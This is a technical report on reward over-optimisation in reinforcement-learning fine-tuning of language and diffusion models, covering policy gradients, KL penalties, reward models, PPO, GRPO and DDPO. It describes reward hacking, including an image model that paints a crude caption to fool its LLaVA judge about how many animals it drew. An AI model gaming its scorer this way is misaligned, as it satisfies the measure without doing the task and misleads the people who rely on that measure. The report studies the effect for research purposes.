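# Reward over-optimisation in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language and diffusion models

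## Background: training a generator on a score

Reward over-optimisation is a training failure in which a model's scores keep rising while its outputs get worse. It affects generators, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or other outputs by random sampling, when developers tune them by reinforcement learning. The generator produces a batch of outputs, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a reader would find a summary useful. Moderate tuning against this stand-in tends to improve the outputs, but too much makes them worse, and the score alone does not show when that starts.

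Developers apply this tuning after ordinary training, in which a language or image model learns to imitate a large body of examples. The resulting base model is already fairly competent. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and missing the exact synonym a human writer chose, and that it rewards copying bad examples as well as good ones. Scoring finished outputs lets developers train the model on the qualities that matter.

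### Two examples

Stiennon's team, at OpenAI, wanted a model that could summarise posts from the forum site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). No formula measures the quality of a summary, so they hired labellers to read a post and two candidate summaries and pick the better one. The team trained a second network on about 64,000 of these choices to predict which summary a labeller would pick, and used its output as the reward. They tuned the summariser with PPO, an algorithm that keeps each update small. Labellers then preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation. Part of the gain came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length removed about 5 points.

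In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, with a reward based on each picture's file size after JPEG compression. Each prompt named one of 398 animals and the resolution stayed at 512 by 512 pixels, so only the content of the picture could change the file size. They chose file size because captions on the internet rarely mention it, so users cannot request it in a prompt. Rewarding small files removed the backgrounds and made the animals smooth, while rewarding large files filled the pictures with fine noise and sharp edges.

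The training algorithm receives only a single number for each finished output, whether that score comes from a labeller's opinion or a byte count.

### Why ordinary gradient training cannot use such scores

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The developer writes the error as a smooth function of the model's parameters, computes how the error changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training a model to imitate human-written text fits this pattern, because the probability the model assigns to the text varies smoothly with the parameters.

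When the score is computed on sampled text, the chain of derivatives from the score to the generator's parameters breaks at the sampling step. Suppose a small change in the parameters raises the probability of the word "beach" from 0.30 to 0.31. The generator still draws either "beach" or some other word, so the score of the text either stays the same or jumps, and there is no gradient to follow. This is true even when the scorer is a differentiable neural network.

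Sampling is less of an obstacle for images, because pixel values are nearly continuous, but the scorer may still be an obstacle. A JPEG encoder rounds numbers and returns a byte count, and a human judge returns a click. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the general case, where the function may have no derivative or may be a black box with only its output observable. A score of this kind is called a non-differentiable objective.

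### The policy gradient

The way round is to leave the score alone and differentiate the probabilities. Write p(y; θ) for the probability that a generator with parameters θ produces the output y, and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, which sums over every possible output:

J(θ) = Σ p(y; θ) r(y)

The reward of a given output does not depend on θ, so the gradient falls only on the probabilities:

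∇J(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇p(y; θ)

Nobody can sum over all possible texts. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p = p ∇log p, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the generator's own outputs:

∇J(θ) = Σ p(y; θ) r(y) ∇log p(y; θ) = E[ r(y) ∇log p(y; θ) ]

This is the basic policy gradient, where "policy" means the generator viewed as a decision-maker. To estimate it, we draw some outputs, score them, multiply each score by the direction in parameter space that makes that output more likely, and average the results. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it can come from any source. For a language model, the log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model already computes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the same derivation for longer chains of decisions. The simplest form of the algorithm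 is called REINFORCE.

For example, a generator might produce A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, with a single parameter θ controlling the odds, so that p(A) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The derivative of log p(A) with respect to θ is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and that of log p(B) is −0.2. If A earns a reward of 11 and B a reward of 10, the true gradient is 0.2 × 11 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 10 × (−0.2) = 1.76 − 1.60 = 0.16. The gradient is positive, so θ should rise, and increasing θ by 0.16 raises the probability of A from 0.200 to about 0.227.

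The trouble is how noisy the estimate is. A single draw of A contributes 8.8 and a single draw of B contributes −2.0, and neither is anywhere near 0.16. Worse, whenever the generator draws B, the update makes B more likely, simply because 10 is a positive number. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward before multiplying. This leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so the expected value of b ∇log p is b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. It can change the noise enormously:

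| Output drawn | No baseline | Baseline 10.2 (the mean reward) | Baseline 10.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.2) | 8.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| B (probability 0.8) | −2.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation | 4.32 | 0.24 | 0 |

It takes about 730 draws to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient without a baseline, but only two or three with the mean reward as the baseline. The reward minus the baseline, r − b, is called the advantage and measures how much better an output did than expected. Noise is a persistent weakness of the method. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) describes it as well known that these estimates vary far more than gradients computed by differentiating through the score, where those exist.

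The last column of the table shows that the mean reward is not the best baseline, and that in this toy case the best one removes the noise. Practitioners mostly do not try to use the optimal baseline. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, derived it and found that it can outperform the expected reward by an arbitrarily large factor in constructed examples, but that the two usually perform about equally well.

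### Diffusion models

The formula needs log p(y; θ), which is impractical to compute for a finished image from a diffusion model, the kind of model Black and colleagues tuned. A diffusion model is trained by adding random noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, 50 times in Black and colleagues' experiments. At each step it draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose centre comes from the network. The whole sequence is called the denoising trajectory. Computing the probability of the final image would require summing over every trajectory that could have produced it, which is infeasible, but a simple formula gives the probability of each step. Black and colleagues therefore apply the policy gradient to the steps, treating denoising as a series of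 decisions with one reward at the end.

### KL divergence

Nothing in the policy gradient keeps the generator near its starting point. In the two-output example A is worth only one point in eleven more than B, yet the expected reward is highest when the generator never produces B again. Anyone who runs such training needs a measure of how far the generator has moved, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned model P and a base model Q it is

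D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If training changes the example generator's probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats. It rises to 1.54 nats when the probability of A reaches 0.99, and to its maximum of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, when the generator always produces A. This maximum is low because the base model already produced A one time in five. If the base model had produced A one time in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats for a generator that always produces A. For text, the divergence adds up along the sequence, so an average of 0.223 nats per token over 48 tokens gives 10.7 nats.

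In practice, people estimate the sum instead of computing it in full. Lambert explains that it is enough to sample from the tuned model and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Engineers often call the quantity "KL distance", although it is not symmetric. Swapping P and Q in the first calculation gives 0.193. Many training runs multiply the quantity by a weight called beta and subtract the result, the KL penalty, from the reward.

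The divergence measures only how far the model has moved. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note that a model can move far in directions that do not affect the reward, and that a very small, targeted change can alter its behaviour greatly.

### Where the reward comes from

For qualities that no formula captures, the usual choice is a reward model: a network, typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, which learns from human comparisons. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that a judge picks output y₁ over output y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training then minimises, over all the labelled pairs,

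L = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

If the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the judge's choice and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scale so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss also covers only the sort of text that labellers saw. It does not directly constrain the scores of texts unlike any in the comparisons, and a generator may well start to produce such texts during training.

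A reward model can be about as accurate as a single labeller and still have exploitable biases. On news summaries, which it had not been trained on, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Yet when an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the shorter version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%. Some learned scorers are trained on ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. The LAION aesthetics predictor, which Black and colleagues also used as a reward, was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images from 1 to 10.

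Automatic metrics are cheaper than human labels. ROUGE, the traditional metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their tuned model. A metric that helps to rank weak outputs can therefore be useless for ranking better ones.

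Another model can act as the judge. Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for matching their prompts by having LLaVA, a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text), describe each picture. They then measured how close the description's meaning was to the prompt's. For text, developers can give a language model two answers and instructions for comparing them. Lambert reports that these judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy.

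Finally, a fixed rule or program can compute an exact reward, such as the size of a file, whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests. Exact rewards don't depend on a learned estimate of what people prefer, but the rule may still not capture what its author intended.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the intended goal

Most confusion about over-optimisation comes from conflating three things. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is the measure that researchers treat as the truth when they check the result. The third is what people actually want, which no experiment measures directly.

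In the summarisation work, the proxy was the reward model and the gold reward was a fresh round of human comparisons. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and measured the scores the large model gave as they optimised against the proxies. This makes precise curves affordable, but it also means that "worse" in their results refers to a lower score from that one large model.

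Human gold rewards have limits too. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained the labellers to match it. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even the intended standard was imprecise. Stiennon and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so the human gold reward did not match the goal. For tasks where people disagree about what is good, they doubt that researchers' labels should serve as the standard.

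In this report, over-optimisation means the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw it when they tuned a series of summarisers with increasing strength against an early reward model. Light tuning improved the summaries, but further tuning made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. A gap between the proxy and gold rewards is not enough to meet the definition, because the gold reward may still be rising, only more slowly. Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. Lambert points out that an over-optimised model really has improved on the proxy, even on new examples, and that the fault lies in the measure. Gao and colleagues connect the effect to Goodhart's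 law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." which has several varieties with different causes.

Reward hacking is a narrower term for gaining reward through a specific flaw in the scorer without doing the intended task. Black and colleagues found a clear case when they trained a model to draw a given number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. The tuned model stopped drawing the right number and instead painted a rough caption into the picture, in one case "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the caption as evidence of the number.

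Their file-size experiment failed in a different way. When the reward favoured large files, the pictures eventually became pure noise. File size was measured correctly, so there was no flaw in the encoder to exploit, but the reward did not require the picture to still show an animal. Black and colleagues, like much of the literature, call both cases over-optimisation, but the repairs differ. A better judge might have caught the problem with the turtles, while no improvement in measuring file size would have stopped the pictures from turning into noise.

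## Setting up PPO for a language model

Stiennon and colleagues tuned their summariser with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that makes several updates from each batch of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The basic policy gradient justifies only one update per batch, because after that update the samples no longer come from the current model. Schulman and colleagues found that further updates on the same samples often damaged the policy, and PPO adds a safeguard against this.

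To apply PPO to text, developers treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the situation in which the model chooses it. The reward still belongs to the whole response. One training iteration goes as follows:

1. Sample a response to each prompt in a batch, and record the probability the model gave to each token.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model.
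3. Subtract the KL penalty, or KL term.
4. Estimate an advantage for each token, not just for the whole response.
5. Make several clipped updates to the model on this batch, then throw the batch away and return to step 1.

Stiennon and colleagues used batches of 512 summaries for their 1.3-billion-parameter model and 256 for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. They made four passes over each batch and stopped after a million summaries, or roughly 1,950 iterations for the smaller model and 3,900 for the larger.

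Mistakes can start at the sampling step, where the recorded probabilities must be those of the distribution that produced the text. A developer who samples at a low temperature (a setting that favours the most likely tokens) but computes probabilities at the normal one gets the wrong gradient. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who introduced this recipe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, avoided the problem by building the temperature into the model before training. Interrupted jobs can also cause errors. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, warns in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that restarting unfinished responses from scratch biases the batch towards short ones, which are more likely to finish before the interruption. Its system saves each token as it is generated and resumes from the last one saved.

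### The reward and its KL term

For a prompt x and a response y, the reward that Stiennon and colleagues maximised is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, and π_SFT is the base model, which has already been trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Suppose a response scores 1.5 and the log-ratio is 5 nats, which makes the tuned model about 148 times as likely as the base model to write it. With β at 0.1, the KL term is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.0. If the tuned model is less likely than the base model to write a response, the log-ratio is negative and the KL term raises the reward. This can happen for a single response because the KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio over many responses.

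Implementations usually subtract each token's share of the KL term at that token and add the reward model's score at the last one.

Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term. It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to explore and discourages it from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the summaries close to those the reward model saw during its own training. Ziegler and colleagues had a further use for it. Their labellers judged only the style of a text, so they relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. When they removed the term from a run that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", and two separate samples for one prompt began with the same words. (They set β differently from task to task, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05; a later section takes up how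 to choose it.)

### Advantages and the value network

The whole response gets one score, which does not directly show which tokens helped. PPO handles this with a value network, or critic, which takes the prompt and the tokens so far as input and predicts the net reward still to come. Developers train it alongside the policy by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the estimated rewards. Its prediction serves as the baseline in the policy gradient and, unlike a fixed average, can change from token to token.

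If the value network predicts 0.7 before a certain token and 0.9 after it, and the token's share of the KL term is 0.02, then the token did better than expected by 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.18. In general this one-step surprise is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at token t and V(s_t) is the prediction before it. PPO adds up the surprises from that token onwards with shrinking weights, a method called generalised advantage estimation:

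A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The full formula also discounts later rewards, but developers normally set the discount factor to 1 for text, which removes the discounting. When λ is 0, the advantage depends entirely on the value network's predictions. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus the prediction at token t. Lowering λ makes the advantage less noisy but more affected by the value network's errors.

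Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. In a 48-token summary, this gives the surprise at the last token, where the score arrives, a weight of 0.95^47, or about 9%, in the first token's advantage. The advantages of early tokens therefore depend mostly on the value network's predictions. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in *Back to Basics*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained for dialogue, and reward increased with λ across all four values. In that setting, the value network's errors did more harm than the extra noise from a higher λ.

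The value network could share most of its parameters with the policy to save memory. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two completely separate, because updates to a shared network can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training, when the value predictions are still poor. They initialised the value network from the reward model, which had already been trained to score summaries. Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine the policy with the reward model instead, but could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 human labels against two million sampled responses, so keeping the shared network good at both tasks required many passes over the labels, and it overfitted.

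The separate design may require holding four models in memory at once: the policy, the base model, the value network and the reward model. For Stiennon and colleagues' larger summariser, these total about 27 billion parameters. Training the policy and value network takes further memory.

### The clipped update

Write ρ_t for the probability that the policy now gives to token t divided by the probability it gave when it generated the batch. The ratio is 1 before the first update and drifts as the updates proceed. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

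min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where clip forces the ratio into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2. At a ratio of exactly 1, the gradient of this expression is the ordinary policy gradient, A_t ∇log π.

If the advantage is 0.3 and the ratio has reached 1.3, the unclipped product is 0.39 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The minimum is 0.36, which no longer depends on the ratio, so the token contributes no gradient. The outcome is different for a token with a negative advantage, because the minimum then picks the other product:

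| Advantage | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.21, gradient active | 0.36, no gradient |
| −0.3 | −0.24, no gradient | −0.39, gradient active |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If a good token has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the gradient remains and pushes the probability back. *ECHO* (2026) derives the same rule as a gate on each token's gradient, equal to 0 in the two saturated cases and 1 everywhere else. The ratio can still leave the clipping range, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can move it further.

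Clipping matters more for networks trained from scratch than for pretrained language models. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective by training small networks from scratch on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. With pretrained language models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that switching it off did no harm. They argue that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so destructively large updates are rare. In their runs the policy changed slowly between batches, so the finding may not hold when a developer makes many more updates per batch.

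### Two different limits on change

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, so people often confuse them. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, which changes with every new batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the base model, which in this recipe stays fixed for the whole run.

A policy can therefore stay within the clip range at every step and still end up far from where it started. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and training raises it by a factor of 1.2 per batch, the edge of the usual range. After 20 batches its probability is 0.38. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model trained on almost a hundred times as many batches. The KL penalty grows with the accumulated change. The token's log-ratio is now 3.65 nats, so a β of 0.05 subtracts 0.18 from the reward each time the model uses the token. But the penalty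 does not prevent a single update from being too large.

The names add to the confusion, because Schulman and colleagues also tested a "KL penalty" as a substitute for clipping. Their penalty measured divergence from the previous policy, and at its best setting it scored 0.74 on the robotics tasks. Like clipping, it limits how much each update changes the policy, but it doesn't prevent gradual drift from the base model.

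### Where the recipe came from

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI put these parts together in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four candidate texts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. They then used PPO to tune GPT-2 on two million sampled texts, with the KL term in the reward. In one task, the model continued a book excerpt in a positive, happy style. About 5,000 choices were enough for labellers to prefer the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

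Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 labeller choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and it did so 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones in 96% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues disagreed, and suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. These labelling problems led Stiennon and colleagues to train their labellers more closely. Stiennon's team also used larger models and separated the value network from the policy, which Ziegler and colleagues had not done.

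The 2019 project is also known for a bug in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers say this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. (This makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole of R, including the KL term, so that the second restored the penalty.) OpenAI had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to halt a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line. Without the KL term, which preserves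 fluency even when the reward is wrong, the bug would probably have produced only a broken model.

### Doing without the value network

The value network takes a lot of memory and compute, and it is hard to train well for text because usually only the last token receives a score. Two popular alternatives replace it with a simpler baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them with one another.

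REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) gives each of k responses the advantage

A_i = R_i − (average reward of the other k − 1 responses)

Ahmadian and colleagues revived this older estimator for language models. They treat the whole response as a single action, so they don't need token-level advantages, and they drop the probability ratio and the clip. They keep the KL term in the reward.

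GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the ratio and the clip. It gives every token in a response the same advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and moves the KL term out of the reward and into the loss, where it no longer enters the advantage. The two methods treat four responses like this (leaving the KL term aside):

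| Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| 0.0 | −0.53 | −1.07 |

The leave-one-out figure is the distance from the group mean multiplied by k/(k − 1), so the main difference between the columns is the division by the standard deviation. Because of that division, the GRPO column would be the same if the four rewards had been 0.510, 0.504, 0.502 and 0.500, even though differences that small from a learned reward model may well be noise. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to rare outcomes. In a group of 64 answers, a lone correct one gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1.0 for each correct answer when half the group is correct.

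A group in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, gives no gradient apart from the KL term. If the model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, more than half of its groups of 64 answers will be all correct. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to collect samples with non-zero advantages in a buffer and update the model only when there are enough to fill a batch.

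DeepSeek's original run started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. The run made only one update per batch, so the ratio was 1 whenever the algorithm computed a gradient, and clipping had no effect. In this form, GRPO is close to REINFORCE with a group baseline.

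Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO directly. They trained Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 judge the outputs against reference texts. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that each method won:

| Method | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
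|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The simpler methods won every comparison, but the size of the gap in the last column is doubtful. PPO's dialogue responses there averaged about 16 tokens and RLOO's about 61, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong or needed more tuning. The researchers also did not check GPT-4's judgements against those of humans. Their results are good evidence that a pretrained model can be fine-tuned without a value network. However, they did not study over-optimisation, so the results do not show which method holds up better under long training against a flawed reward.

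### What recent training runs use

GRPO is now the usual starting point for reasoning models, largely because it uses less memory. Lambert notes that it keeps two copies of the language model in memory instead of three, not counting any reward model, although developers often run it with many more samples per prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, puts the memory saving at close to half and uses GRPO for nearly every run it describes.

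DeepSeek has continued to use GRPO, including for the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), R1-Zero started from the V3 base model and learned from rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. For its V4 models, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate experts in different domains. It then distilled more than ten of them into one model, which generated its own text and learned to match the experts' probabilities on it. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that, for tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself replaced the conventional reward model and judged outputs against written criteria.

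Other groups have modified parts of GRPO, including ByteDance, which built a variant called DAPO. REINFORCE++ normalises advantages across the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. GSPO applies the ratio to whole responses, which makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token), according to *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026). CISPO, from the MiniMax-M1 project, clips the weight on an update instead of cancelling the update, according to the survey of these methods in *APPO* (2026).

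The loss associated with the Kimi models, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has no clip at all. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) writes it as the squared error

( (1/η) log[ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − r(x, y) + b(x) )²

where π_t is the last policy, b is a baseline and η sets the step size. The error is zero when the log-ratio equals η(r − b). If η is 0.1, a response that scores one point above the baseline should become about 1.11 times as likely, and the loss pulls its probability back if it overshoots.

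PPO with a value network is still used. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using both PPO and GRPO, with 16 attempts at each task for each algorithm. The PPO critic started from the same base model as the policy but had its own optimiser and a learning rate ten times the policy's.

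## Setting up policy gradients for diffusion and flow models

PPO needs the probability of each output, which is intractable to compute for a finished image, so Black and colleagues train on the individual denoising steps. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), is the starting point for much of the later work on images.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

At each step the network takes the current noisy image x_t, the prompt c and the step number t, and outputs the centre μ of the Gaussian from which the sampler draws the next image, x_{t−1}. The standard deviation σ_t depends only on the step. The log-probability of the draw is

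log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

This is exact and needs only the network's output at that step. For a single coordinate of the image, if the centre is 0.50, σ is 0.10 and the sampler draws 0.56, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the centre is (0.56 − 0.50)/0.10² = 6. A positive advantage moves the centre towards 0.56 and a negative one moves it away. The scorer can be a black box, as with text.

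The pieces correspond to those of the language-model recipe as follows:

| | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt, step number and current noisy image |
| Action | Next token | Next, less noisy image |
| Policy | Probabilities over the vocabulary | Gaussian around the network's output |
| Score arrives | At the last token | At the last step, for the finished image |

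Every earlier step earns zero, so the total reward of a trajectory is just the score of its final image.

### The two DDPO estimators

The simpler version of DDPO is REINFORCE applied to the steps. Writing x_0 for the finished image,

∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

As with text, this estimate supports only one update per batch. The other version allows several by multiplying each step's term by PPO's probability ratio ρ_t, computed for the denoising step instead of a token:

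∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) Σ_t ρ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Black and colleagues also clip the ratio, as PPO does. They used these settings with Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Setting | One update per batch | Several updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 50 | 50 |
| Images per iteration | 256 | 256 |
| Updates per iteration | 1, on all 256 images | 4, on 64 images each |
| Clip range | None | 0.0001 |
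| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Each iteration calls the scorer 256 times but trains on 12,800 denoising steps. A run of 50,000 images took about four hours on a large cluster of Google TPUs. For the same number of scorer calls, the version with several updates reached slightly higher rewards.

The clip range is 2,000 times narrower than the 0.2 that Schulman and colleagues suggested, and Black's team found that they needed a value this small. The right value also depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-probability over the image's coordinates. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which has 16,384 coordinates at this resolution, so averaging divides the log of the ratio by 16,384. A clip range copied from one codebase may therefore do nothing in another, or block almost every update.

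The reward in these formulas is normalised. For each prompt, Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the scores, subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, all the pictures from a prompt that tends to score well would look like successes. GRPO normalises rewards in much the same way, but within a single group of outputs.

A prompt on which the model always fails gives no training signal, however the scores are normalised. For example, the base model never succeeded on "a dolphin riding a bike". It learned to draw this only because the training set also contained easier prompts with other animals, and what it learned from those carried over to the dolphin.

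Stable Diffusion also relies on classifier-free guidance, which complicates training. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them in a way that amplifies their difference. With the guidance weight of 5 in these runs, the combined prediction is five times the prediction with the prompt minus four times the prediction without it. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction with the prompt, performance fell rapidly after the first round. They suspect that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated. Training on the combined prediction solved the problem.

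### Measuring KL divergence step by step

DDPO has no KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar method at the same time and included one. They wanted to penalise the divergence between the finished images of the tuned model and those of the base model. That quantity is as intractable as the probability of an image, so they penalise an upper bound on it:

D( p_θ(x_0) ‖ p_base(x_0) ) ≤ Σ_t E[ D( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) ]

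The proof has two parts. First, discarding the intermediate images cannot make two models easier to tell apart, so the divergence between their final images is at most the divergence between their whole trajectories. Second, both models start from the same noise, so the log-ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps, which gives the sum on the right-hand side.

Each term on the right is the divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and different centres, which equals ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2σ²). If training shifts the centre by 0.1 standard deviations at one step, that step contributes 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats. If all 50 steps shift by that much, the sum is 0.25 nats, and the divergence between the distributions of finished images is at most that amount.

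The shift in this calculation is the length of the whole vector. If each of the 16,384 coordinates moved by 0.1 standard deviations, the KL would be 82 nats for a single step and about 4,100 nats for the full trajectory. KL figures from image models can therefore look very large compared with those from language models.

A KL divergence of ten nats in an image run does not describe the same amount of change as ten nats in a language run. For text, the sum over tokens is the exact divergence, because the text is the entire trajectory. For images, the sum over denoising steps is only an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of final images, because it also counts changes in the denoising path that lead to the same image.

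Fan and colleagues also simplify the gradient of the penalty. Changing the model affects both the divergence at each noisy image and which noisy images the model produces later. They ignore the second effect to save computation, and report that this works well in practice.

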